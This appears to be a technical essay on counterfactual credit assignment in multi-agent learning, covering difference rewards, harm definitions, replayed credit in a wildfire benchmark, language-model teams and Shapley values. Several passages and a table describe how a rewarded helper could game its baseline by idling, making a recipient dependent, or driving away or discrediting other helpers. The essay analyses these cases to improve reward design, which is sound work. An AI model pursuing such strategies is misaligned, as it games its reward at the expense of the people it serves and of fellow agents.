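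Wolpert and Tumer tried three baselines: staying at home (which they call the null action), attending on all seven nights, and attending each night as one-seventh of a person (the average action). No agent could do the last of these, but the designer only needs to put the numbers into the formula. Across 100 runs, groups with the average-action baseline quickly reached the best possible total. Groups with the null baseline also learned quickly but settled at a lower total, which Wolpert and Tumer call "quite good". Groups with the every-night baseline or the shared reward did poorly.

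In further versions, each agent had to attend on a set number of nights a week, from two to six. The null baseline was worse than the average one every time. The every-night baseline matched the average one when agents had to attend on six of the seven nights. A baseline thus seems to work best when it resembles what the agent would typically do. Wolpert and Tumer report that the average baseline "almost always" gives far better results than the null one, and it also did best in their work on choosing measuring instruments.

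The average-action baseline has the advantage because it removes noise from the reward. In a week when every night is overcrowded, any choice lowers the total, so under the null baseline the agent gets a negative reward whatever it does. It learns that the week was bad, but not much about whether its night was better than the others. The average-action baseline subtracts the effect that a typical choice would have had in the same week, so the remaining reward depends mostly on which night the agent picked. However, the agent needs to know the attendance on all seven nights to calculate it, while the null baseline requires only the attendance on the agent's own night.

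In teaching slides on these papers, José Vidal also advises designers to try to use the agent's average action. He adds that it was not yet known how well the approach would work in more complex domains.

This advice is circular, because the average depends on the agent's own behaviour. Suppose B is idle, and A brings the medicine with probability p and otherwise stays at home. The average benefit is 10p. A's credit is 10 − 10p when it goes and −10p when it stays at home. Going always earns 10 more, so A learns to go. But as p rises, the credit for each delivery shrinks.

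| How often A delivers | Credit for delivering | Credit for staying at home | Average credit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of days | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| 50% of days | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| 90% of days | 1 | −9 | 0 |

A's average credit is 0 at every level of helpfulness, so the scheme does not work as a wage. If the designer estimates p from A's recent record and does not fine A for idle days, A can also profit from being unreliable. It could stay home for a month to bring its average down to 0, and then earn 10 a day until the average catches up, while a helper who came every day would earn nothing.

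Wolpert and Tumer describe a related difficulty. Computing the exact average requires knowing how often an agent takes each action, but using that average in the reward changes the agent's behaviour, so the average is no longer accurate. In their experiment, they avoided this problem by giving each night a fixed weight of one-seventh. They call this approximation very crude, since trained agents do not choose nights evenly, but it still beat the null baseline. A designer who pays real helpers could base the fixed average on other people's past behaviour, so that A cannot lower its own benchmark by being lazy.

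Inserting an average action can also give a different answer from averaging the outcomes. Suppose B is always at the crate of medicine, which takes two people to lift, and A joins B on half the days. The average outcome is 5. But if the designer inserts "half of A" into the formula, the result is 0, because one and a half people cannot lift the crate. Wolpert and Tumer expect inserting the average action to be a good approximation when total value changes smoothly with the agents' actions, as it does at the bar.

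### Whether the other helpers would react

If A does not go, B may notice and go instead. A baseline with *fixed others* keeps B's actual action, while one with *responding others* includes B's response.

Suppose A can bring the medicine now at a cost of 3, and it will be worth 10. If A does not go, B will bring it later at a cost of 1, when it will be worth 9. If A goes, B stays at home. Total value is 10 − 3 = 7 if A goes and 9 − 1 = 8 if B goes, so A should stay at home.

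With fixed others, the designer removes A's trip and leaves B at home, where B actually was. The recipient would then have nothing, so A's credit is 10. A's trip costs it 3, so it gains 7 by going, and it goes. With responding others, B would go if A didn't, so A's credit is 10 − (9 − 1) = 2. That does not cover the cost of 3, so A rightly stays at home.

Holding the other helpers' actions fixed gives the wrong answer here because B is reacting to A. If all the helpers choose at once, without seeing what the others do, B cannot react to A, so the two baselines give the same answer.

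Wolpert and Tumer's remedy of erasing everything A influenced also removes B's trip, so the comparison world has neither A nor B. If A goes, its credit is 10, or 7 after subtracting its cost of 3. If A stays at home and B goes, A's credit is 8, which is B's 9 minus B's cost of 1. A again prefers to stay at home.

Their method requires the designer to know only the formula for total value, what everyone did, and which actions A affected. According to the companion paper, the erased world need not be one that could ever have happened, and nobody has to work out how events would have unfolded in it. The disadvantage is that A earns 8 for doing nothing while B does the work. That is harmless when the reward is a number inside a computer, but someone paying real helpers this way would soon run out of money.

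If the baseline lets the other agents respond to A's absence, the designer has to predict what B would have done, and A may be able to influence that prediction. If the designer comes to believe that B would not have come, A's credit for the same trip rises from 2 to 10. A therefore has a reason to spread the word that B is unreliable, or to drive B away before the episode begins. A whole-episode baseline would account for A driving B away only if the episode started early enough to include it.

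The choice also comes up in medicine. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a trial in which untreated patients get extra care. The *total* benefit of the treatment compares treated patients with patients who got the extra care. The *direct* benefit compares treated patients with how they would have fared with neither the treatment nor the extra care. Richens and colleagues think most people who ask how beneficial the treatment is want the direct benefit, because the extra care is a flaw in the trial. But a hospital that will always give untreated patients extra care should use the total benefit to decide whether the treatment is worth its price.

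### What the recipient would have done alone

The recipient may also act differently if no one helps. Suppose B is unavailable, but the recipient could fetch the medicine herself and end up with a welfare of 8 after subtracting her effort. If A brings it, her welfare is 10, so A's credit is 2. A's trip is worth making if it uses up 1 unit of value, but not if it uses up 3. If the designer assumed that she would otherwise go without the medicine, A's credit would be 10, and A would make the trip even if it used up 9. Total value would then be 1, compared with 8 if she had fetched the medicine herself.

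This gives A a motive to make her less capable. If she lost the ability to order her own medicine, A's credit for each later delivery would rise from 2 to 10. A could cause this without injuring her, by doing everything for her until she forgot how. A baseline that begins before A arrived avoids this problem, because in that world she still knows how to order it.

The same baseline properly credits teaching. Suppose A shows her an easier way to get the medicine, and she nets 9 each time from then on. She gains 1 point with each dose compared with a world without A, so A's credit keeps growing even if it never visits again. A one-step baseline with no look-ahead gives A no credit on those later days, because A is doing nothing then that the designer could remove.

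Recovery without help should be handled similarly. In an example from Richens and colleagues, 50% of patients survive a disease untreated and 80% survive with treatment. If survival is worth 10, a doctor who receives 10 for every survivor gets an average of 8 per patient, but the treatment adds only 3. The designer usually cannot tell which survivors would have died without it. If the treatment never hurts anyone, 30 of every 80 survivors would have died without it, so a fair average reward would be 3.75 per survivor.

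But paying 3.75 for each survivor rewards a doctor for choosing easy patients. A doctor who can recognise patients who would survive anyway can treat only them and earn 3.75 each time without saving anyone. The baseline must therefore use whatever the doctor could see about each patient beforehand. A patient who is certain to recover without treatment then has a baseline of 10, so treating her earns no credit.

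### Benefit, harm and pre-emption

Philosophers arrived at the same subtraction when they tried to define harm. According to the *counterfactual comparative account*, an action benefits someone if she would have been worse off without it, and harms her if she would have been better off. Richens and colleagues turned this into formulas. Write U for the person's actual welfare and U* for her welfare if the agent had taken some *default action* instead. Then

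benefit = E[max(0, U − U*)] and harm = E[max(0, U* − U)],

where E is an average over what might have happened under the default, given everything that did happen. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected change in welfare, so for a single helper without costs it equals the average difference reward.

Some information is lost when only the difference between the two parts is reported. Richens and colleagues compare the treatment above, which cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, with another that cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergy. Both have an 80% survival rate. The results for 100 patients, relative to no treatment, are as follows:

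| | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Second treatment | 40 | 10 | 30 |

A difference reward would be the same for both treatments. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors favour the first because it never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. They let a designer express this preference by subtracting λ times the harm from the person's welfare, where λ is the extra weight given to harm. A helper with a positive λ will sometimes turn down an action that would have been better on average. The designer also cannot work out the harm from survival rates alone, because they are identical for the two treatments.

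The best-known objection to the comparative account is *pre-emption*, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack made him no worse off, and on the comparative account it did him no harm. Most people find this absurd. The same problem arises with help. If A brings the medicine when B was about to, A's delivery made the recipient no better off, yet it seems obvious that A helped her.

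Beckers and colleagues reply that the comparison leaves out some of the facts. Their definition of causation lets the analyst hold certain facts as they really were while changing the suspected cause. The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman, because he was already dead. If the analyst keeps that fact and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Carried over to help, the same method keeps the fact that B did not supply the medicine, removes A's delivery, and finds that A caused the whole benefit of 10. (Beckers and colleagues do not think that benefit is always the mirror image of harm, so this extension is not theirs.)

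Richens and colleagues reply that the question is ambiguous. In one of their examples, Alice steals $1 from Bob and thereby prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The two cases have the same causal structure, yet many people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. They conclude that no single formula can fit both judgements. We want the direct harm, with Eve's behaviour fixed, for the theft, and the total harm, with Eve free to act, for the shooting.

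They also argue that the method of Beckers and colleagues finds harm where there is none. Suppose a soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried to rescue him, and another shoots him because the officer does not. The soldier dies either way. But if the analyst holds fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. A reward based on this method could penalize a helper for a loss it had no power to prevent.

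Pre-emption is a weak objection to using the total effect to guide a helper's choices, for the same reason that a duplicate delivery rightly earns nothing. Measured by the direct effect, A's trip is worth 10, which is why A went at a cost of 3 when B would have gone at a cost of 1. Pre-emption is a stronger objection to using the total effect to decide who deserves thanks.

The other dispute is about the default action. Bob is worse off if Alice keeps her golf clubs than if she gives them to him, but few people would say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues therefore make "not giving" the default. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him. They offer no general rule for picking the default, so whoever asks the question must supply it.

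When credit is used as a reward, the default changes the size of the reward but not the incentive to help. Suppose nobody else will bring the medicine. If A is a volunteer, the default is to stay at home, and A's credit is 10 for delivering and 0 for not delivering. If delivering is A's job, the default is to deliver, and A's credit is 0 for delivering and −10 for not delivering. In both cases, delivering raises A's credit by 10. An employer who already pays A a salary may reasonably use the second version, but it would penalize a volunteer for not delivering and give no reward for delivering.

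Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default action, an agent who takes that action can never do harm. Suppose a doctor follows the standard guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the disease. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the formula gives zero harm, although the doctor clearly harmed the patient. They therefore replace the default action with a *default utility*, the level of welfare a person can reasonably expect. An action harms her only if it causes her welfare to be lower than it might have been and her welfare is below that level. Not tipping a waiter harms him in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but not in a European country where he can't.

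Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, not necessarily what the doctor ought to do. They argue that comparing the drug with no drug reveals the harm to the patient. They also point out a weakness in the default utility. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals some money from him, and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with the dollar he could expect, so the theft did him no harm by the definition of Beckers and colleagues.

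This weakness would be serious in a reward. If the recipient's default level is 10 and she has both her medicine and her meal, A could take the meal away, lowering her welfare from 14 to 10, and this definition would count no harm. A default action avoids this problem because every point of welfare counts. The objection about the doctor is still a useful warning, since a designer who sets the default to "whatever the rules require" will give a score of zero to every helper who follows bad rules.

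People can also disagree about which alternatives were available. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse collision and injures Bob, its driver. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured Bob more. Bob compares it with the car warning him, after which he thinks he could have avoided both the fence and the collision. Suppose avoiding injury is worth 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and the collision 0. The car's credit is then 0.5 by the manufacturer's comparison and −0.5 by Bob's.

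Richens and colleagues argue against judging a medicine by comparing it with the best possible alternative. In their example, 16 of every 100 patients die after the first treatment and would have lived with the second. This comparison would count all 16 as harmed by the first drug, even though it never hurt anyone. If every action were compared with the best one possible, no helper could earn more than zero, however much good it did.

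The baselines below cover different questions, so a designer will usually need to choose how to handle time, which action to substitute for the helper's, and how to assume everyone else behaves.

| Baseline | What it pays for | How a helper can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's condition at the start | Any improvement, whatever caused it | Choose people who are about to recover |
| Helper idle for one step | The immediate effect of the latest act | Block another helper or create a need, then meet it |
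| Helper idle for one step, with a forecast of what follows | The lasting effect of each act | Before the scoring starts, begin a task that would end in disaster if it stopped halfway |
| Helper absent from the start | The net effect of its whole involvement | Do the damage before the episode begins |
| Helper's own average action | Doing better than usual | Be idle for a while to lower the average |
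| Action that the helper's job requires | Doing more than the job requires | Argue for an undemanding job description |
| Other helpers fixed | The effect of the act, given what the others actually did | Rush in ahead of someone who could do it more cheaply |
| Other helpers responding | The improvement on what the others would have done | Drive the others away beforehand, or make them look unreliable |
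| Recipient assumed helpless | The whole benefit, including what she could have done herself | Do things for people who can manage alone |
| Recipient coping alone | The improvement on her own efforts and natural recovery | Make her dependent before the episode begins |

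## Estimating what would have happened

After choosing a baseline, the designer has to estimate its value. When A brings the medicine, nobody sees what would have happened if A had stayed at home. The designer can estimate this outcome by rerunning a simulator, training a model to predict it, rerunning a team of language models without one member, or inferring from the record which chance events occurred.

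### Replay with the same luck

*Replay* needs a simulator that the designer can save and restore at any moment. It takes four steps:

1. Save the whole situation just before the helper acts, including the state of the random number generator that produces the chance events.
2. Run the simulator with the helper's actual action and record the total value.
3. Restore the saved situation, replace only this helper's action with the baseline action, and run it again.
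4. Subtract the second total from the first.

Both runs should use the same chance events, a technique known as *common random numbers*. Consider again the recipient with 100 needs worth 4 each, where each of 100 helpers works on half of all days. If the second run redraws the other helpers' luck, the difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of about 28, and the designer needs about 800 pairs of runs to bring the standard error of A's 4 points down to 1. If both runs use the same draws, the other 99 helpers do the same things in both, and a single pair gives exactly 4. The general rule for two outcomes G and G′ is

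Var(G − G′) = Var(G) + Var(G′) − 2 Cov(G, G′).

Sharing the chance events makes the two outcomes rise and fall together. This raises their covariance, which reduces the variance of the difference without changing its average. But each random number has to be tied to a particular event. If the simulator takes its random numbers from a single queue and A uses one fewer when idle, every later event gets a different number and most of the reduction in variance is lost.

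Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, measured this advantage at 32 saved moments in simulated fires. The variance of an agent's credit was 934 times as large with separate draws for the two runs as with shared draws. Fighting the fire could never make it worse in that simulator, yet almost 47% of the credits were negative with separate draws, compared with none with shared draws.

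Replay requires one extra run for each helper at each decision. In 2007, for example, Tumer and Agogino ran an air traffic simulator once more for every agent. Rerunning a single step takes little compute but misses delayed effects, while rerunning to the end of the episode requires a rule for how the other helpers behave. Moghaddasi keeps the other helpers' actions fixed at the step where one helper's action is changed, then lets every agent react to what it observes in the replay.

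### A learned critic

Foerster and colleagues designed COMA for cases in which these extra simulations are unavailable or too expensive. It replaces them with a *critic*, a learned model that predicts the return from a situation and a set of actions. Write Q(s, u) for the critic's prediction when the situation is s and the agents take the joint action u. The credit of agent i, which COMA calls its counterfactual advantage, is

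Advᵢ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′)),

where the sum runs over every action u′ that agent i could have taken, πᵢ(u′) is the probability that its policy picks u′, and u₋ᵢ lists what the others actually did. The designer first lets the team act and records situations, actions and rewards. Training then adjusts the critic until its predictions match the returns that followed. The designer then puts the critic's predictions into the formula to get each agent's credit.

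When A brought the meal and B the medicine, this formula gave A a score of 14 − 12 = 2. The outcomes of 14 and 10 were known in that example, but in practice both are predictions, and one is about something that did not happen.

Foerster and colleagues feed the other agents' actions into the critic as inputs, so it needs only one output for each action the agent itself could take, and it produces all of them in one pass. With eight agents and 20 actions each, that means 20 outputs. A critic with a separate output for every joint action would need 20⁸, or about 25.6 billion, which is too many to be practical. The critic can also use information that the agents lack, because the critic is used only during training.

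COMA's baseline changes as the agent's policy changes. This does no harm because the baseline only reduces noise, but the same dependence on the policy caused trouble when Wolpert and Tumer used an average action in a reward.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with each unit seeing only its surroundings. On average it did significantly better than other methods that train policies with critics, and its best teams were competitive with central controllers that saw the whole battlefield. These results measure team performance, which can improve even if many of the individual credits are wrong.

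A designer who knows the formula for the reward at each step doesn't need a critic. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) calculate each agent's difference reward at every step and credit an action with the discounted sum of the agent's difference rewards from that step onwards. According to Moghaddasi, Castellini and colleagues found that exact difference rewards outperform COMA.

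### The wildfire experiment

Researchers can use Moghaddasi's simulator, FLARE, to train agents on replayed credit and on a critic's credit in the same task, and then check the critic against replay. A fire starts in a random place on a 64-by-64 grid and spreads partly by chance for up to 100 steps. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight it. At each step, every agent chooses one of 20 actions, each of which combines a move with a way of fighting the fire. The agents can get in each other's way because aircraft aren't allowed to drop water next to a ground crew.

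To compute the replayed difference reward, the simulator deletes one agent's treatment of the fire, reruns that step with the same chance events, and credits the agent with the burning that its treatment prevented. An agent gets nothing if a teammate treats the same cells in the same way. Moving also earns nothing at that step, but the learning algorithm adds later rewards to each action's return, so an agent still learns to travel to the fire.

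Moghaddasi trained teams on four signals, with the same learning algorithm and eight random seeds per signal, and tested every team on the same 30 new fires. The burn score is each cell's burning time, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better. The figures are averages over the middle four of the eight seeds.

| Signal | What each agent receives | Burn score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The team's reward | 26.6% |
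| Local reward | A count of the cells it treats on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Replayed difference reward | The burning its treatment prevented in that step | 20.9% |
| COMA-style critic | The prediction for its action minus the average over its actions | 27.0% |

The replayed reward beat each of the other three signals in all eight pairs of runs with the same seed. Its lead over the shared reward was 5.8 points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 7.7. The lead varied by seed, from less than 1 point to more than 9.

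The result might have depended on the default rules, which let ground crews spray unlimited water but did not let them start a firebreak from burned ground. When Moghaddasi limited the water and relaxed the firebreak rule, the replayed reward scored 11.3%, compared with 17.5% for the local reward and 21.2% for the shared one.

The replay lasts only one step, so an agent gets no credit for a firebreak that stops the fire ten steps later. In the one fire for which Moghaddasi describes the agents' choices, ground crews trained on this reward mostly sprayed water on the flames. A one-step reward could in principle favour leaving some fire to fight later. Under an earlier version of the rules, a hand-written strategy that could see the whole fire did better than these agents when there were more aircraft or three fires at once. The experiment is good evidence that replayed credit improves learning,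 but not that it leads to the best strategy.

In four of the eight runs with the critic, the policy's scores for its actions all passed a limit in the training setup, after which the policy could no longer change. Removing the limit did not help: the critic-trained teams scored 27.3%, against 26.6% for teams trained alongside them with the shared reward. Training the critic on replayed outcomes of some actions the agents had not taken brought the score to 26.9%, still worse than the shared reward with every seed. Giving each agent its own signal was therefore not enough to improve on the shared reward.

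### Why good predictions gave bad credit

Moghaddasi then examined four of the critics whose agents could still learn. They were excellent by the usual standard, R², which is the share of the variation in returns that the predictions accounted for. Their R² was between 0.91 and 0.95. To check the credit the critics assigned, Moghaddasi started from saved moments, ran each of an agent's 20 actions to the end of the fire 16 times with shared chance events, and compared the results with the critic's figures.

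The typical error in the critics' credit was 9 to 16 times the error from giving every action zero credit, so zeros would have been more accurate. With 64 replays of each action, at moments earlier in the fires, the ratio was between 20 and 42. The ratio rises with more replays because noise makes the replayed credit look larger than it is, and extra replays remove some of that noise.

A critic can make such errors and still have a high R², because one agent's action accounts for so little of the return. In the example with 100 needs, each need contributes 4 to the variance of the recipient's welfare, for a total of 400. A critic could be exactly right about the other 99 helpers and about A's average contribution, but estimate the value of A's work as 12 instead of 4. It would then overstate the difference between A's working and idle days by 8, leaving an unexplained variance of 8² × ¼ =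 16 and an R² of 1 − 16/400 = 0.96. A critic that estimates the value as −4, and so would train A to stay at home, has the same R². In FLARE, the typical error in a predicted return was roughly 80 to 160 times the size of the replayed credit.

A second difficulty would remain even if the critic matched every recorded return exactly. Suppose A's policy is to bring the medicine with probability 90% and otherwise stay at home, but in one situation A has always brought it. The recorded return there is 10, but there is no record of the return for staying at home, so the critic has to supply some value x, and A's credit for the delivery is 10 − (0.9 × 10 + 0.1x) = 1 − 0.1x.

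| Critic's value for staying at home | Credit for the delivery | Error on the recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −50 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | −1 | 0 |

Moghaddasi proves the general version, in which changing the value of an untaken action alters the credit but not the fit to the data. The proof assumes that the critic can output any value for any input. A real neural network generalizes from similar situations, which may or may not produce good estimates. In FLARE it seems to have produced poor ones. The critics ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, and untrained critics showed the same agreement.

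The exaggeration alone may not explain why the agents learned so little. The training algorithm rescales the credits in each batch, so multiplying every credit by 20 would not have affected learning, though it would matter a great deal if helpers were paid in cash. Learning depends on whether better actions get more credit, and the replays could not show whether they did.

The noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of replays, so going from 16 to 256 cuts it only by a factor of four. Shared chance events also reduce noise less over a long replay, probably because one changed action leads the agents to different places and the two fires develop differently. Moghaddasi measured precision by dividing the typical size of the replayed credit by its estimated noise. This ratio is about 1 for pure noise and √2, or about 1.4, when the real differences are as large as the noise.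 The standard, set in advance, required the whole 95% interval to lie above √2. The one critic that got 256 replays per action missed it, with a ratio of 2.0 and an interval from 1.1 to 3.0. Testing 20 actions for eight agents at eight moments had already taken more than 300,000 replays.

### Leaving out a member of a language-model team

The state of a team of language models is mostly the text written so far, which is much easier to save than the state of a fire. Moghaddasi describes 2026 work by Chen and colleagues that restores these text histories to measure each model's credit and reports better results than methods with learned critics. A simpler approach removes one model's contribution and lets the others finish without it.

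Li and colleagues take this approach in Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization (CCPO). For each mathematics problem, the Thinker writes four pieces of reasoning and the Solver answers after reading each one. The Solver also answers four times from the problem alone, which supplies a separate solo score to subtract from each joint score. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so CCPO rewards the Solver with a blend of the joint and solo scores, giving more weight to the joint score if the Thinker has been useful in the past.

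For the update to be unbiased, the solo score must not depend on what the Thinker wrote. Generating the solo answers separately meets this condition. Reusing part of an answer that the Solver began after reading the Thinker's notes might save computing time, but it would violate the condition.

An unbiased signal can still be noisier than the one it replaces. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score reduces the noise when that score is closer than zero to an ideal baseline, which is roughly the average joint score. This condition often fails on hard problems. If the pair solves a problem 20% of the time and the Solver alone does equally well, the subtraction raises the average square of the signal from 0.20 to 0.32.

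The usual training algorithm, GRPO, also makes much of the subtraction unnecessary, because it already subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. Suppose all four joint answers are right, while two of the solo answers are right and two are wrong. The Thinker's credits are then 0, 0, 1 and 1. After GRPO subtracts their average, training discourages the first two pieces of reasoning and encourages the last two, although all four led to a right answer and none of them affected the solo answers. Under the shared reward, all four attempts would have scored the same, so GRPO would not have changed the Thinker. A designer could avoid this problem by subtracting the average of the four solo scores from each joint score.

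The measured gains are small. With GRPO, CCPO improved accuracy on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points for each of four models, or 5 to 11 of the 500 problems. Across all the test sets, it beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. With a different training algorithm, GSPO, one model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. Li and colleagues trained each model once per method, so luck could account for many of these differences. They also say the comparison does not correct for the extra computing time CCPO used because of the solo answers.

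There may have been little credit to assign within the team itself. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker after training, accuracy on MATH500 dropped by only 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models they tested.

Removal did worse in a medical task. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera, 2026) describes four models trained to write reports on chest X-rays. Three describe the left, right and central parts of the image, and the fourth combines their descriptions into a report. In the main version, all four receive the same reward, which measures how well the report agrees with a radiologist's. In the other version, each regional model gets the reward for the full report minus the reward for a report that the fourth model writes without that region's description.

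The version with removal scored lower than the version with the shared reward on all seven measures, on both sets of X-rays. For agreement about findings such as pneumonia, it scored 0.518 against 0.556 on one set and 0.478 against 0.516 on the other. On the second set, it also scored worse on every measure than a single model trained to write the whole report.

Baba and colleagues suggest that removing a description puts the fourth model in a situation it never meets in use, where it always works from three. Its report may then get worse both because it lacks the information and because it isn't used to a missing description. Suppose the report's score drops from 1.5 to 1.0, but would have dropped only to 1.4 if the model were used to gaps. The missing description then gets a credit of 0.5 when it was worth 0.1.

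This explains why the credit would be wrong as a payment, but not fully why training suffered. If the regional models work separately, the report without the left-hand description does not depend on what the left-hand model wrote. Any error in that baseline is then the same whatever the left-hand model writes, so it cancels when training compares two of its descriptions. The unfamiliar input could still hurt training by making the baseline report erratic, which adds noise. Baba and colleagues tested only one version, which they call naive.

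FLARE had no such problem, because its rules for the spread of fire apply to any set of treatments. In 256 cases, Moghaddasi compared deleting an agent's treatment, having the agent make the same move without fighting the fire, and having it stand still. All three gave the same one-step credit. A designer with a team of language models could reduce the problem by leaving out descriptions at random during training, so that the fourth model learns to work without them, or by replacing the missing description with another that the same regional model might have written. The second option uses a form of the average-action baseline.

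### Working backwards from the record

Sometimes the designer can't rerun events and has only a record of them, such as that the recipient took the medicine last Tuesday and recovered. The designer can then use a *structural causal model* to estimate what would have happened that Tuesday without the medicine. The model treats each outcome as the result of known causes and hidden random events, so the designer can infer the hidden events from what happened, keep them the same, and change one cause.

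Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use a model for outcomes that fall into categories. Each possible outcome i has a probability pᵢ and a random number gᵢ from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the outcome that occurs is the one with the highest value of log pᵢ + gᵢ. Over many draws, this reproduces the probabilities exactly. The estimate takes four steps:

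1. Write down the probability of each outcome given what the helper did.
2. Draw many sets of random numbers and keep only those that produce the recorded outcome.
3. Replace the probabilities with those for the baseline action.
4. Find the outcome that each of the kept sets now produces, and average over them.

The second step can waste many draws if the recorded outcome was unlikely. Oberst and Sontag also give a faster method, which draws the highest value first and then draws the others from the values below it.

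In the example from Richens and colleagues, 80% of patients recover with treatment and 50% without. Out of 1,000 draws, the patient recovers with treatment in about 800, and in about 500 of those she also recovers without it. A patient who recovered after treatment therefore had a 62.5% chance of recovering anyway. If recovery is worth 10, the doctor's credit for her is 10 × 0.375 = 3.75, the same as the fair reward worked out earlier for a treatment that never hurts anyone.

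The results match because, with two outcomes, this model assumes that a treatment that raises the chance of recovery never harms a patient who would have recovered without it. This assumption cannot be confirmed from the record. If the treatment saves 40 patients in every 100 and kills 10, the recovery rates are the same as if it saved 30 and killed none, but half of the survivors would have died without it, and the credit for each survivor is 5. At the opposite extreme from the model's assumption, it saves 50 and kills 20, and the credit is 6.25. In every case, the average is 3 per patient after subtracting penalties for the patients it kills. A designer who wants only the average effect of an action therefore doesn't need to assume how many patients it harms, but one who rewards individual recoveries does. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) offers a wider family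 of models for making that choice.

The method also needs accurate probabilities. If A visits mainly on days when the recipient is already improving, and the record leaves this out, the estimate will overstate how much A's visits helped. The problem is harder over many steps, because one different outcome can change everything that follows. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows how to repeat the calculation for each step of a recorded sequence, which requires probabilities for every situation the recipient might have been in.

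Counterfactuals are easier to estimate for language models, because a designer who runs the model can read the exact probability of each next word. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers the random numbers behind a text that a model has already written. A designer could in principle use the same random numbers to run the Solver with and without the Thinker's notes, although this would help less once the two answers had diverged.

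### Checking the estimates

The simplest check is whether an agent whose actions make no difference earns nothing. To run it, the designer should find or create cases in which nothing the agent does can matter, for example by disconnecting its controls. Testing an idle agent isn't enough, because under the average-action baseline an agent that could have helped but didn't gets negative credit. FLARE's critics failed this check. In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases examined for each critic, all 20 actions led to the same return in each of the 16 replays, yet the critic still gave them different credits.

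For a language-model team, the designer can send the Solver a blank message in place of the Thinker's reasoning and score it as if the Thinker had written it. The credits should average zero. Individual credits will vary, and their spread measures the noise. If the Solver is right half the time, a Thinker that contributed nothing would get +1 on a quarter of attempts and −1 on another quarter.

The other check is to compare the estimated credit with replay on a random sample of decisions, including actions that the agents rarely take. The designer can first check whether the estimates are closer to the replayed credit than zeros would be. Before judging the order of the actions, the designer should also split the replays in half and see whether the halves agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the halves in Moghaddasi's test scored 0.002, 0.147, −0.449 and 0.104 for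 the four critics, so 16 replays were far too few to show which actions were best.

If no simulator exists, the designer can run an experiment instead. Suppose A's meals are estimated to add 4 points per visit, and the recipient's welfare varies by about 5 points from day to day. If A visits on 50 days chosen at random out of 100, the difference in average welfare between days with and without a visit has a standard error of 1, which is small enough to distinguish a credit of 4 from a credit of 0. For medicine that the recipient cannot safely miss, the designer can randomise only who brings it. This compares A with B, but the value of having any helper at all must be estimated another way.

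## Shapley values: dividing the whole benefit

Even perfectly estimated difference rewards may not add up to the total benefit. Suppose the benefit is 10. If both helpers are needed to lift the crate of medicine, each is credited with the full 10, so the rewards total 20. If each helper brings its own dose and either dose would have been enough, neither gets any credit and the rewards total 0.

This does no harm in training, because a helper learns only from how its own options compare. But some rewards are limited. A sponsor who values the recipient's recovery at 10 will not pay 20 for it, and a laboratory that divides 1,000 hours of computing time among its agents according to their contributions cannot give out more than 1,000. The same problem arises with reputation when people add up claims of credit. Suppose ten charities fund a clinic that saves 100 patients, and the clinic would have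 closed if any one charity had pulled out. Each charity can truthfully report that 100 patients would have died without its funding, and a donor who adds up the ten reports will count 1,000 lives saved.

Scaling the difference rewards to fit the budget does not always help. The sponsor could halve the two credits of 10 for the crate, but the two credits of 0 for the duplicate doses would stay at 0 whatever the scaling factor. Scaling also breaks the alignment proof, because the scaling factor depends on what each helper did. The standard way to divide the whole benefit is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953.

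### The formula and its axioms

Write n for the number of helpers, N for the whole team, and v(S) for the welfare the recipient would have if only the helpers in group S took part. Costs stay out of the calculation. Helper i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of helpers in S. The right-hand bracket is what i adds by joining S. The left-hand bracket is the share of all n! possible orders of joining in which exactly the members of S come before i. These orders are imaginary, so it makes no difference who really arrived first. The credit in a difference reward is what i adds when it joins last, which has a weight of 1/n in the Shapley value.

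Shapley showed that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is everything the team achieved beyond what would have happened with no helpers.
- *Symmetry*: two helpers who would add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
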